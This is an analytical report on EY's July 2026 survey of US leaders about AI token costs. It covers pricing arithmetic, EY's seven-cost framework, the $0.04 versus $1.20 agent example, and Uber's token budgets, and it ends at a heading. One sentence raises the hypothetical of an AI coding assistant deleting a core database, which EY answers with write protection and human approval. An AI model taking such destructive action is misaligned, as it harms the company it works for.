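# EY's July 2026 survey on AI value and rising token costs

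## What EY asked, whom it asked and what it found about token costs

On 28 July 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of 534 senior leaders in the United States about their organizations' use of artificial intelligence. Its lead finding was that 82% of leaders whose organizations were investing in AI said their organization was concerned about its token use and the resulting costs. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. According to EY (2026), senior executives had put rapid adoption first for years but were now weighing AI's cost against its value. Some of the same leaders said token costs had made their organization rethink its AI rollout, and more than twice as many of them reported widening it as narrowing it.

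The July 2026 release reports the fifth wave of the EY US AI Pulse Survey, which EY has run every spring and autumn since 2024.

### Tokens, and the ways companies pay for them

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, each of which may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token in English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word. The model also generates its answer in tokens. In its release, EY defines tokens more loosely, as units of data that models use to process inputs and generate outputs, but it means the same thing.

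AI companies set one price for the tokens that go into a model and a higher one for the tokens that come out. Two refinements matter for the bill. Many current models work through a problem in "reasoning" tokens before they begin the visible answer, and OpenAI bills these as output although the user does not see them as part of the answer. And when a customer sends material that the model has recently processed, the provider usually charges a much lower price for the repeated part, an arrangement known as prompt caching. In its rate card for large customers, OpenAI gives the cost of one request as a simple sum:

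cost = (input tokens × input price) + (cached input tokens × cached price) + (output tokens × output price)

Suppose an employee pastes a 3,000-word report into a chat window and asks for a 300-word summary. The report is about 4,000 input tokens. The model might generate 1,600 reasoning tokens in addition to the summary's 400 or so, for a total of about 2,000 output tokens. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The request therefore costs 8 cents, with 2 cents for input and 6 cents for output. Nearly 5 cents of the total is for reasoning that the employee never reads.

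The cost depends a lot on the model. At OpenAI's current prices, the same token counts would cost just under 3 cents with GPT-6 Sol and 14 cents with the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. In practice, the counts would also change because models split text into tokens differently and write different amounts, so OpenAI advises customers to compare the cost of a whole task rather than the price per token.

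A company's token bill is the total cost of all its requests. If 100 employees each send 20 requests like this one on each of 21 working days, they send 42,000 requests a month. At 8 cents each, the monthly bill is $3,360.

Many companies do not pay this way, or did not until recently. Under seat pricing, the usual arrangement for office software, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee per user, regardless of use. A standard seat in ChatGPT Business, OpenAI's plan for smaller companies, costs $25 a month on monthly billing, according to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*. The same 100 employees would then cost $2,500 a month whether they sent five requests a day or forty, as long as they stayed within the plan's usage limits. Metered at 8 cents a request, five a day would cost $840 a month and forty a day $6,720. The two arrangements cost the same at about fifteen requests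 a day. Seat pricing also lets a finance department know the bill before the invoice arrives, which metered pricing does not.

Usage-based billing means charging for the tokens consumed, with or without a seat fee on top. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, now sells its plan for large organizations this way. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee covers only access, and the company charges for every token at its standard API rates, the list prices developers pay when their programs call a model directly. Employees have no personal allowance, and on contracts arranged by Anthropic's sales staff, one person's heavy use adds to the organization's monthly invoice. Anthropic has stopped offering its older flat-fee seats to new enterprise customers and moves existing ones to usage-based billing when their contracts come up for renewal. OpenAI has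 similarly replaced charges based on the number of messages with token rates for enterprise customers on its token-based agreements.

Metering matters more once companies use agents. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. In its report on the third wave, EY defined agentic AI more broadly, as systems that make decisions and act on their own to pursue complex goals, with limited supervision. An agent fixing a fault in a program might search the code, open several files, change a line, run the tests, process the error message and try again. Each step is another call to the model, with its own input and output tokens. A separate EY paper on the economics of agents puts the cost of a chat at $0.04 and that of agent orchestration, the coordination of many such steps, at $1.20.

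### Whom EY asked, and when

EY's US firm, Ernst & Young LLP, hired an outside vendor, which ran the survey's fifth wave online from 24 April to 17 May 2026. The answers were at least ten weeks old when EY published them.

The 534 respondents were decision-makers in US jobs at the level of senior vice president or above. In its headline EY attributes the change of direction to "C-Suites", a term for chief executives, chief financial officers and the other officers with "chief" in their titles. The sample is wider than that, since in most large companies senior vice presidents rank below those officers. Nor did all the respondents work in business. They came from ten industry groups:

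- health
- life sciences
- energy
- technology, media and telecommunications
- government and the public sector
- consumer products and retail
- advanced manufacturing and mobility
- financial services
- private equity
- real estate, hospitality and construction

In the third and fourth waves, the vendor surveyed 50 people in each group, including private equity and health. For the fifth wave, EY puts the margin of error at four points in either direction when all respondents are counted together.

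Four waves came before this one:

| Wave | Dates of the survey |
|---|---|
| First | 29 April to 6 May 2024 |
| Second | 24 September to 4 October 2024 |
| Third | 17 to 30 April 2025 |
| Fourth | 19 September to 16 October 2025 |

EY states that it kept the definition of the audience and the recurring "tracking" questions the same throughout, but the other topics have changed with the technology. EY's (2024) release on the second wave emphasized energy. About half of the leaders expected cloud computing to raise their organization's energy consumption over the following year, and 69% were concerned about the cost implications of increased AI use. The third wave was the first to include questions about agents. EY's *AI investments surge, but agentic AI understanding and adoption lag behind* (2025) reported that about 34% of leaders said their organization had started to implement agentic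 AI, and 14% said it had done so fully. For the fourth wave, EY (2025) examined what companies did with the time and money that AI saved them, and reported that far more of them put the gains back into AI, research or training than cut jobs. The fifth wave's main subject is token costs.

### What the leaders answered

EY put the token questions to two groups, and the percentages are easy to misread without knowing which group gave them. The wider group is leaders whose organizations are investing in AI. The narrower group is the subset of those leaders whose organizations also use tools that require tokens.

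| What leaders said of their organization | Share | Who was asked |
|---|---|---|
| It is concerned about token usage and related costs | 82% | Leaders at organizations investing in AI |
| It actively monitors token usage and has clear budget limits for it | 64% | Leaders at organizations investing in AI |
| Token usage and costs have caused it to reconsider its approach | 98% | Leaders at organizations investing in AI and using token-based tools |
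| It is reconsidering the scope of its AI rollout by expanding it | 37% | Leaders at organizations investing in AI and using token-based tools |
| It is reconsidering the scope of its AI rollout by reducing it | 15% | Leaders at organizations investing in AI and using token-based tools |
| It is speeding up its AI rollout | 29% | Leaders at organizations investing in AI and using token-based tools |
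| It is slowing down its AI rollout | 15% | Leaders at organizations investing in AI and using token-based tools |

More leaders report a rethink than report concern, partly because the higher figure comes from the narrower group that uses token-based tools, and partly because "reconsider" is a broad term. An organization counts towards the 98% whether looking at its token costs led it to roll AI out to more departments or to stop.

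The 64% figure covers companies that both monitor token usage and have clear limits on spending. A company that does only one of these would not fit the description, so the remaining 36% are not all companies that do nothing.

The shares of the group that are expanding and reducing scope add up to 52%, so at least 48% chose neither. The shares that are speeding up and slowing down their pace because of token costs add up to 44%, so at least 56% are doing neither.

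Some press reports departed from EY's wording on scope. CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, reported that 37% of businesses "are expanding" their planned AI implementations. EY wrote that token costs have caused these organizations to reconsider the scope of the rollout "by expanding it", which could mean that they are discussing an expansion or that they have already begun one. The trade site TechInformed wrote that costs had led organizations to consider expanding. EY's Polish firm also said "consider" when it reissued the results in August, in a release that appeared as infoWire.pl's *Badanie EY* (2026).

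The Polish release and TechInformed's report also break the 98% down by what organizations are reconsidering, which the American release leaves out. The most common answers, at 37% each, are vendors' pricing models, such as whether they charge per user or by usage, and how to divide AI investment between business functions, such as customer service and finance. Next, at 35% each, are how the organization budgets for AI and which use cases it prioritizes. Some 32% are reconsidering which employees should have access to AI tools, and 30% are reconsidering where to host their AI workloads, including whether to run them on their own premises or in the cloud.

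These six shares add up to 206%, so respondents could evidently give more than one answer, and leaders in the narrower group named about two of the six on average. Most of the items concern who gets AI, what work it is used for, whose machines it runs on and how it is priced. An organization can change any of these without using less AI overall, which is how nearly all organizations can be rethinking their approach while so few are reducing their use.

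EY presents the token results as effects of "agentic vibe coding", its term for employees building software with the help of AI agents, and much of the rest of the release is about in-house software built this way. EY also asked how much organizations spend on AI in total and whether they see a positive return on it. The token questions were about attitudes and decisions. As TechInformed noted, EY's published results do not include how much the respondents' organizations spend on tokens or what share of their AI budgets that represents.

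## EY's reading: from adoption to value

In the July release Dan Diasio, who leads EY's AI consulting worldwide, described companies as starting to set priorities instead of merely driving adoption. The release gives his reasoning in a few sentences. A fuller version appears in a series of papers that EY calls "Total Cost of Agents", which opens with EY's *Unlocking agentic value*, co-written by Diasio. Put together, the argument runs like this:

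1. Agents turn a cost that companies could predict into one that varies with use, and part of that cost never appears on the AI vendor's invoice.
2. When costs are rising and hard to forecast, saved time is not enough to justify them.
3. Holding back from AI has a cost too.
4. Companies must therefore choose the uses in which AI earns most, and measure what each of them earns.

According to EY, many boards first approved AI projects on the pitch that they would replace an expensive but predictable wage bill with a cheaper and equally predictable software bill. An agent's cost is harder to predict than a flat seat fee because it depends on how many steps the agent takes, and a single session can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. EY cites one financial company's projection that nearly a third of software developers will use up their monthly token allowance early.

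EY suggests that prices could also rise, because AI providers may be absorbing some of the cost of computing and will eventually pass it on. A few lines later, it refers to the end of "vendor-subsidized pricing" as though the subsidy were established, but it gives no figure for the subsidy.

Diasio says that "AI saves time" is "no longer a sufficient business case" when costs are rising and hard to estimate over the long run. An employee who finishes a report an hour early draws the same salary, so the company gains only if it can pay for fewer hours or if the employee spends that hour on something useful. Under a flat monthly fee, a company could be vague about this because it could lose no more than the fee. With metered agents, every use adds to the bill, whether or not anyone makes use of the time saved.

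EY's page of survey results describes leaders as weighing the price of transformation against "the cost of inaction". Neither the release nor the first paper gives a figure for that cost. The argument depends on inaction having a cost, because otherwise a company worried about its token bill could simply use less AI.

In a statement that CIO Dive quotes from EY's report, Diasio describes AI as a technology that "moves the goal posts every six weeks", and argues that organizations must choose their initiatives deliberately and drive them "through financial value" or make no progress. In the release he adds that the priorities should be "doing different things, not the same things differently". EY's *How agentic AI can help unlock enterprise value at scale* (2026) estimates that 25–30% of AI's potential value lies in automating work inside a single business function, and 70–75% in agents that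 work across functions. An agent inside customer service might draft replies to complaints, while one that works across functions might also check the warehouse, issue the refund and correct the faulty product listing. Agents that work across functions are also likely to take more steps and spread their costs over more budgets, so following EY's advice to pursue value could easily lead to a larger token bill.

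Two steps in the argument are weaker than the rest. A variable cost can still be predictable. Factories pay for electricity by the meter and budget for it without much trouble because they know roughly how much each product takes. EY itself compares watching tokens alone to "managing a factory by watching the electricity bill". Agents would be different if their token use per task were unstable, but EY asserts this more than it shows it. Rising costs also don't imply that companies should do different things, since they could do the same things with cheaper models.

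### Seven costs, of which three usually reach the budget

EY's framework divides the total cost of an agent into seven categories. EY says that most companies include only the top three in their business cases, and that the others tend to appear later, as a company runs more agents.

| Cost | What it includes | Where it shows up | Usually in the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and calls to models | Input and output tokens, reasoning, retries | The model vendor's invoice, after the work is done | Yes |
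| Subscriptions and licenses | Contracts with model providers, software licenses, spending commitments to cloud vendors | Several vendors' invoices | Yes |
| Platform infrastructure | The systems that run and coordinate agents | The cloud bill | Yes |
| Governance | Safeguards, cybersecurity, audit procedures, human review | Risk and compliance budgets, often as staff | No |
| Organizational change | Retraining, redesigned jobs, union negotiations | Workforce, training and consulting budgets | No |
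| Failure and recovery | Correcting errors, repairing the company's reputation | Nowhere, until something goes wrong | No |
| Possible taxes on agents | Taxes and reporting duties that governments are exploring | Nowhere yet | No |

EY says companies learn some AI costs only after the work is done, and that the costs fall in separate budgets that nobody fully adds up. Its example is a software developer's AI assistant. Two years ago, the company paid a fixed price per seat. Now it pays for tokens as well as the seat, and the platform that coordinates the agents appears on the cloud bill. Engineers need retraining, and someone has to review what the agents write before it goes live. In rare cases, an assistant could also cause a disaster, such as deleting a core database. EY considers that kind of failure too catastrophic to price and wants companies to rule it out with write-protected systems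 and human approval for anything irreversible.

The list is a useful checklist, particularly for human review, which a company can easily mistake for work its staff already did. It is less precise as a way to account for costs. EY's *What is the true cost of an AI agent?* (2026), which came out five days before the survey, widens the seventh category from taxes to compliance, which already appears under governance. It also lists cloud services under platform costs and cloud infrastructure under infrastructure costs. A company that filled in the list line by line could count the same bill twice.

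EY also does not publish the typical size of any cost category in the framework, or a source for its claim about what most companies budget for. Its web version of the first paper describes tokens as "only a fraction of total cost", without giving the fraction. Watching the token bill is a reasonable way to manage an agent's cost if tokens make up 80% of it, but not if they make up 20%.

### The interaction that went from $0.04 to $1.20

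EY gives amounts for only one example, a customer-service assistant that answers questions about products. In the older design, the software looks up the relevant information and the model writes an answer, at a cost of $0.04 per question. In the newer design, an agent plans its approach, reasons, uses tools, hands parts of the job to other agents and tries again when a result is poor. This costs $1.20 per question, or 30 times as much. For a service desk that handles 100,000 questions a month, the monthly bill would rise from $4,000 to $120,000. If more retries then raised the average cost by half, the company would pay another $60,000 a month for the same number of questions.

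EY attributes the figures to its own analysis of customer-service systems it has observed. It does not publish how many deployments it looked at, which models they used, how many tokens each design consumed or how much the cost varied from one question to the next. The period is also uncertain, since EY dates the older assistant to two years ago in the text but three in the accompanying chart. The example is best read as an illustration of what can happen when a company rebuilds a chatbot as an agent, and it cannot support a general claim that agents cost 30 times as much as chats.

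The comparison also leaves out what the customer gets. EY labels the two versions "same workflow", but a system that plans and retries may well answer questions that the older one would have passed to staff. Whether $1.20 is expensive depends on how often that happens.

### Owners, spending limits and break-even

EY recommends that companies put one executive in charge of what agents cost and what they earn, with a title such as Head of Agent Economics. Before expanding their use of agents, companies should set up what EY calls circuit breakers, which are spending limits, caps on the number of calls and automatic shut-offs for each agent, workflow and business unit. The business case for an agent should include its full cost from the start. Every agent should also have a measure of value from its first day, such as revenue, speed, quality or reduced risk, and companies should not approve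 or renew an agent if nobody can state its output per dollar.

That last requirement is hard to meet, because the same paper says it is "almost impossible" today to state what a unit of agents' work consumes. It also conflicts slightly with the view of EY's own economist, Daco. In *Four AI misconceptions that deserve greater scrutiny*, he lists the belief that AI costs little to deploy as a misconception, which fits EY's case well, but he also expects the gains to come gradually, as firms redesign processes and retrain workers. A company can reconcile the two by measuring from the first day without expecting an immediate profit. If it cut every agent with a poor early score, it would lose some that pay off late.

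EY conveys urgency by citing a June 2025 prediction by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. EY adds that companies are more likely to cancel projects if they expand their use of agents before setting up FinOps, the practice of tracking, allocating and controlling variable technology spending, but it doesn't compare companies with and without FinOps. Gartner's figure is a forecast, although EY's web version calls it a poll.

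The first paper promised a sequel on break-even, the point at which gains cover costs. On 21 September, Daco (2026) took up the subject in *Agentic AI ROI*, asking "Can AI pay for itself?" He argues that a company has to understand the full cost of its AI before it can work out the return, and that payback has to account for value and growth as well as tokens.

EY's two customer-service figures can show why the full cost matters. Suppose that a question costs $8 when a member of staff handles it, that the simple chat settles 30 questions in 100 and the agent 60, and that staff handle the rest. (Only the $0.04 and the $1.20 are EY's.)

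| For 100 questions | Simple chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| AI cost | $4 | $120 |
| Staff cost for the remaining questions | $560 | $320 |
| Total | $564 | $440 |

The agent costs 30 times as much as the chat and still saves the company $124. It breaks even if it settles 14.5 more questions in every hundred than the chat does (the extra $116 in AI costs divided by $8). But the saving is only $1.24 per question. If human review, retraining and correcting errors add more than that, the agent loses money, though a business case based only on the vendor's invoice would still show a gain. The saving also depends on the company paying for fewer staff hours or making good use of the hours saved, which is Diasio's point about saved time. If it does, saving time is still a good business case, even at the higher price.

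EY has begun to apply the advice to itself. In August 2026 International Accounting Bulletin, drawing on a Bloomberg report, wrote that EY was hiring a head of agent economics to run a new "AI value realisation office". Errol Gardner, who heads EY's consulting business worldwide, told Bloomberg that the personnel, technology and finance departments could not be expected to manage a workforce of agents. In April EY introduced token budgets for staff in areas of heavy use, such as software development. It has also built routers into some internal tools to send each task to the most suitable model and use fewer tokens. The routers do the same things more cheaply, which differs from what Diasio recommends to others. EY was still recruiting the head of the office at the time of the report, so there was not yet any evidence from it that the arrangement works.

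### EY's interest, and the evidence that would bear it out

EY sells advice on the problems it describes. It promotes EY.ai Value Blueprints, a consulting offer marketed as a way to turn AI into measurable business results, at the end of the first paper's web version and beside the survey findings. The table of seven costs lists consulting among the budgets that cover organizational change. EY also sells agents. Its *Agentic AI* advertises ready-made ones, along with services in which mixed teams of people and agents take over a client's non-core work. A client persuaded by EY's argument would keep buying AI and might well buy help managing it, and EY can supply both.

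The recommendation is also older than the survey, and rising token costs gave EY a new reason to make it. In EY's December 2025 release, which was not about token bills, Diasio was already urging organizations to move from "a productivity mindset to a growth agenda". In May 2026 EY invited industry analysts and large clients to a two-day summit in New York. TBR, a firm that analyzes the consulting industry, described EY in *Global Analyst Summit 2026* (2026) as leading with "value creation" to carry its consulting business into its next phase.

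EY's diagnosis could be right even though EY stands to gain from it. EY works with large companies that are paying these bills, and it has had to limit its own employees' token use. It makes sense to check whether people who gain nothing from the diagnosis agree with it.

On unpredictable costs, there is some support, though much of it comes from EY's rivals:

- Tom's Hardware's *The AI tokenmaxxing party is crashing over spiraling costs* describes leaked audio of a meeting at Accenture, another large consulting firm. Staff there recognized that they had very little way to predict what a task would cost or whether using AI for it had real value. Accenture sells AI services too, but its staff were not addressing customers, which makes this more telling than a published report.
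- TechInformed's *Token costs change how companies spend on AI, EY finds* cites a survey of FinOps practitioners. The difficulties they reported most often were seeing AI costs, allocating them to business units and determining their value, which closely matches EY's picture of scattered budgets.
- McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that a customer-facing agent at some banks can cost as much as $20,000 to $30,000 to run for a single-agent workflow and $100,000 to $200,000 for a team of agents. Like EY's example, it suggests that the design of the system drives the cost, and like EY's example it is a consulting firm's own analysis.
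- KPMG (2026) surveyed 204 leaders at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, at almost the same time as EY. Only 35% named managing AI costs and understanding usage-based pricing as a barrier, so the difficulty is common without being general.

Companies' own records would be better evidence than any of these. If EY is right, monthly spending on the same agent should vary widely even when its workload does not, and a full account of the agent's cost should include large sums outside the vendor's invoice. If spending steadies after a few months of experience, the problem is learning to budget, and the case for new executives and offices is much weaker.

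The recommendation to be selective has the least evidence behind it. In December, EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* covered a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by EY and Oxford Economics, an economic research firm. Only 6% said their organizations could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them, and EY linked such controls to savings. But the respondents reported the savings themselves, and a well-run company is likely to have both good controls and low costs without one causing the other. A better test would compare the accounts of companies that narrowed their AI spending to a few uses, before and after the change, with those of similar companies that kept rolling AI out to everyone.

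## Two other readings: a sign of success, or spending without proven returns

EY treats rising token bills as a reason to choose AI projects more carefully. Others drew different conclusions from the same bills in the spring and summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison thinks the bills are high because companies finally have AI tools worth paying for. Skeptics, including several business reporters, think companies have spent more than they can justify with proven returns. Both sides cite the ride-hailing company Uber, and its record gives some support to each.

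### Customers who wince and pay

In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison (2026) reports that his coding agents consumed tokens worth $2,180 at list prices over 30 days, for which he paid $200 through two personal subscriptions. He had assumed that large companies got similar discounts, but Anthropic and OpenAI were moving those customers to list prices. In April 2026 both also released new models that cost more to use. Willison's explanation is that the two companies have reached "product-market fit", a startup term for having a product that enough customers want and will pay for.

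Willison supports this with rough arithmetic. In February ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, but only 50 million paid for it. If subscribers paid $10 to $20 a month, AI companies would need one to two billion of them for four years to cover $1 trillion of infrastructure. At $200 a month, which he thinks companies will pay for an employee who uses agents, about 100 million would be enough. Software engineers, whose time is expensive, use agents most. Willison expects the market to spread well beyond them, since a coding agent can automate anything a person can do by typing commands into a computer.

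Willison also counted the vendors' job openings and found that 229 of OpenAI's 703 and 105 of Anthropic's 390 were in selling to large customers or supporting them. Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing capacity, and he infers that most of this was for serving customers rather than training models. The job counts are weak evidence, because a company also hires salespeople when its product is hard to sell. The SpaceX contract is better evidence, though only of what Anthropic expected.

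The best advice Willison ever heard on pricing was that a customer should "suck air through their teeth and then say yes". He thinks this describes both Uber's overspending and Microsoft's decision to cancel many of its engineers' licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Microsoft case is a poor fit because a customer who cancels has said no. Microsoft wanted its engineers to use its own agent, but a reporter's sources said that money was also a reason. If overspending and cancellation both support the theory, it is hard to see what a customer could do that would count against it.

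The responses in EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) fit Willison's reading better, because far more respondents were widening their AI rollout than narrowing it. Leaders who thought they were being overcharged for something useless would presumably report cutting back. But the respondents were describing their own plans, and a company can widen a rollout because it has found value or because it is afraid of falling behind.

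### What the AI companies' revenue shows

Money that customers have actually paid is firmer evidence than plans. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts about AI with what happened. Skilled forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies were at $100 billion by July. (Annualized revenue takes a recent period, often a month, and scales it up to a year, so it is a measure of current speed and not of what a company earned over twelve months.)

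Todd's figure, an annual rate of $100 billion, comes from the research group Epoch AI, which treats the revenue as a practical measure of how useful today's models are. On the day EY published its survey, Axios (2026) reported an estimate of about $120 billion from an investment research firm, with Anthropic accounting for about 60% of it. The two estimates differ by about a fifth, and both were made from outside the companies.

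Willison wrote in May that the companies' stock market filings would show how real the moment was. Anthropic filed in October. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company earned that revenue in the first half of the year and had a net loss of $80.7 billion. The loss is weak evidence against Willison's argument because it has little to do with selling tokens. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Anthropic's rising share value forced it to revalue notes it had issued to investors, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. Willison had cited a rumor that second-quarter revenue would reach $10.9 billion. If that was about right, first-quarter revenue was about $5.4 billion, and it doubled in the second quarter.

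That is strong evidence that customers are paying, but much weaker evidence that they are getting their money's worth, because careless spending would produce the same revenue for a while. Some companies were even rewarding employees for using more tokens, which created part of the demand. Whether customers keep paying once they have seen the bills and had time to react would distinguish the two explanations, but the filing is ambiguous on that point. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's very fast growth slowed in the third quarter, just after several large customers had begun to limit use, but he expects it to have picked up again in the fourth. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, so it needs the demand to last for years.

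### Uber's leaderboard, budget and cap

Skeptics rely more on what happens inside companies than on totals, and Uber became their standard example. In *Uber COO Says AI Lacks ROI*, McLaughlin grants that many corporate leaders say they are getting value from AI, but writes that "hype is outpacing reality in plenty of cases".

Early in 2026 Uber encouraged its staff to use AI tools, especially Claude Code, as much as possible, and set up an internal leaderboard to motivate them. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, describes a ranking of teams by total use, while Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, describes a ranking of engineers. Other companies shared this practice, which was nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". Under either ranking, engineers could move up by wasting tokens.

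Quartz, drawing on Forbes, reports that the share of Uber's engineers using Claude Code rose from about a third in February to 84% in March. A typical engineer spent $150 to $250 a month, and the heaviest users spent $500 to $2,000. Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, used $1,200 of tokens in two hours during a demonstration he ran.

In April, Tech Newsday's *Uber's AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) reported an interview in which Neppalli Naga said he was "back to the drawing board" because the budget was already gone. Angelo writes that the money for AI coding tools lasted four months, but Mills (2026), in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, writes that Uber used up its IT budget in the first quarter, probably meaning its AI budget. Neither gives the amount in dollars, so an outsider can't tell whether Uber spent a lot or budgeted very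 little.

Willison thinks it was the latter. He argues that Claude Code "only got really good in November", so a budget that Uber set in 2025 could hardly have allowed for the demand in 2026. This is a convincing explanation of the overrun, but it doesn't settle whether the work was worth the money, a question that Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, raised in May.

Macdonald made his remark on the podcast Rapid Response, after the host mentioned another chief executive who was not getting the gains from AI in engineering that he had hoped for. According to the transcript, Masters of Scale's *Uber's swerve on gas prices, hotels & a driverless future*, Macdonald replied that the headline numbers on AI-written code and token use were amazing, but that when he asked senior engineering leaders how many shelved projects had gone ahead as a result, "that link is not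 there yet". He said Uber might be shipping more, but it was very hard to connect the numbers with, say, 25% more useful features for consumers. Uber would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against the cost of staff, he said, and without a direct link to useful features "that trade becomes harder to justify".

Press coverage made Macdonald's remarks sound more definite than they were. Quartz wrote that he had concluded that greater token use was not yielding a matching rise in features. He had said that Uber could not show such a link, and that it might become clearer over the coming quarters and years. Willison complained that there "really isn't much there", but he had at first left the sentence about trading off tokens against jobs out of his quotation. He added it two days later at the suggestion of Mills, a reporter at Axios. That sentence matters because an executive who is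 ready to make that trade needs to know what the tokens produce. Uber was already making it, as its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had told investors that the company was slowing hiring to offset its spending on AI. Khosrowshahi was more positive about the results, saying that the tools gave employees "superpowers".

On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had given every employee a separate limit of $1,500 of tokens a month for each agentic coding tool, such as Claude Code or Cursor. The limits did not apply to other software. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) called the cap a rational response and much more sensible than a leaderboard. He also used it to estimate how much Uber thinks the tools are worth. An engineer who uses two tools to the limit costs $36,000 a year in tokens, about 11% of the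 $330,000 that the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi lists as median annual compensation for Uber's software engineers in the United States.

The same calculation works for the bills that Quartz reported:

| Engineer | Tokens per month | Tokens per year | Share of median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user, spring 2026 | $150–$250 | $1,800–$3,000 | 0.5–0.9% |
| Heaviest users, spring 2026 | $500–$2,000 | $6,000–$24,000 | 2–7% |
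| Two tools used up to the cap | $3,000 | $36,000 | 11% |

If an engineer's time is worth what Uber pays for it, the typical user has to save at most about 20 minutes in a 40-hour week to cover the cost of the tools. Someone who reaches the spending cap on two tools has to save more than four hours. The first is easy to believe and the second is at least plausible, which is the best argument for Willison's side. But Uber benefits from saved time only when it puts that time to good use, and Macdonald could not find that link. The cap is also weaker evidence than Willison suggests, since it is the most Uber will let one person spend, not a measure of what Uber gets back.

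Other companies besides Uber pulled back. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta and AT&T were also capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. Duolingo, the language-learning company, stopped considering AI use in performance reviews after staff objected that this rewarded using the tools rather than getting results.

### More use for about the same money

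In early August Neppalli Naga announced that the tokenmaxxing era was coming to an end, but he did not mean that Uber was using AI less. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said that AI spending was "broadly stable" while adoption kept growing, according to Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases*. Later that month the engineer Uday Kiran Medisetty reported in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026) that weekly requests to agents had grown 9.4 times since February, and that total AI spending had been roughly level since April.

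Uber breaks its bill down into six terms:

total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

Uber wants the first two to grow, because they reflect people using the tools. It worked on the other four. For example, when an agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper now runs on a cheaper model by default. Uber also stopped loading descriptions of every available tool into each session. With more than 100 tools installed, the descriptions had added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the opening prompt, and the agent sent them again every turn, even when no one needed the tools. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak.

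These results are impressive but easy to overstate. The growth in requests dates from February and the level spending only from April, and Medisetty's chart shows that costs rose over the whole period, so Uber did not get nine times the use for the same money. Mills's headline says that Uber cut its AI costs, but only the cost per request and per session fell, while the total held steady. Neppalli Naga also wrote that the savings did not come from restricting access, which seems inconsistent with a cap that Uber had confirmed two months earlier. By late August, Medisetty was describing a softer system. Engineers had one spending allowance across all the coding tools they used interactively, with alerts as they approached it, and a manager could approve a higher one. Uber seems to have replaced the cap, though Medisetty doesn't mention it.

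Uber's experience only partly supports Willison's argument. Its use kept growing after it took the leaderboard away and saw the bill, when a company caught up in hype would probably have let use fall. But Uber also refused to let its spending grow with use, partly by moving work to cheaper models, including open-weight ones (models that anyone can download and run). This matters because Willison's claim depends on customers paying full price as well as finding the product worth having, and they can find it worth having without paying full price for every task.

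The skeptics' main point also still holds. Medisetty reports that agents account for more than 70% of pull requests, the proposed code changes that engineers review before adopting them. For agents that run unattended, Uber tracks the cost of each merged change, code review or alert, and quality measures such as how often it has to reverse a change. These measures improve on counting tokens, but they cover only engineering, and Medisetty gives no figure for the useful consumer features that Macdonald was asking about.

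### Where the readings part

Willison and the skeptics agree that use has soared and that the bills surprised the people paying them, and neither side praises leaderboards. They disagree on three questions, and EY's account also depends on the answers.

The first is whether companies have changed what they do. Willison would expect them to complain, cut waste and keep buying. If the skeptics are right, caps and cancellations should spread, and use should fall wherever managers stop pushing it. For EY's claim of a pivot to hold, companies must be dropping some uses of AI in favor of others that earn more. Uber cut waste, but it has published little about whether it dropped any uses.

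Costs may also not stay high. If other companies can do what Uber did, the costs that caused alarm in spring 2026 may prove to be a first-year problem, and EY's case for new executives and budgets would be less urgent. AI companies would have a harder time, because their revenue would depend on customers finding new work for agents faster than they learn to do the old work cheaply.

The last and hardest question is whether the work pays off, which can't be determined from revenue or usage. Leaders' own reports are mixed. Nearly all of EY's respondents said they had seen a positive return, but in a July survey covered by CIO Dive, only 23% of companies saw value they could report to their board, down from 32% earlier in the year. To answer the question, a company would have to do what Macdonald described and trace its spending beyond the code to the projects that would not otherwise have been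 done.

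## Does the survey show a change of course?

EY wrote in its July release that executives "are shifting their strategies" after years of rapid adoption, and the title of its results page, *The reckoning over AI cost and value has begun* (2026), also implies a change. To show a change, a survey needs the same measurement from two dates. EY has that for spending, and the figures suggest slow growth rather than a change of course. For tokens, it has data only from spring 2026. Those data are decent evidence that American executives were worried about AI costs and were reviewing their plans, but not that they had been doing anything different a year earlier.

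### What counts as reconsidering

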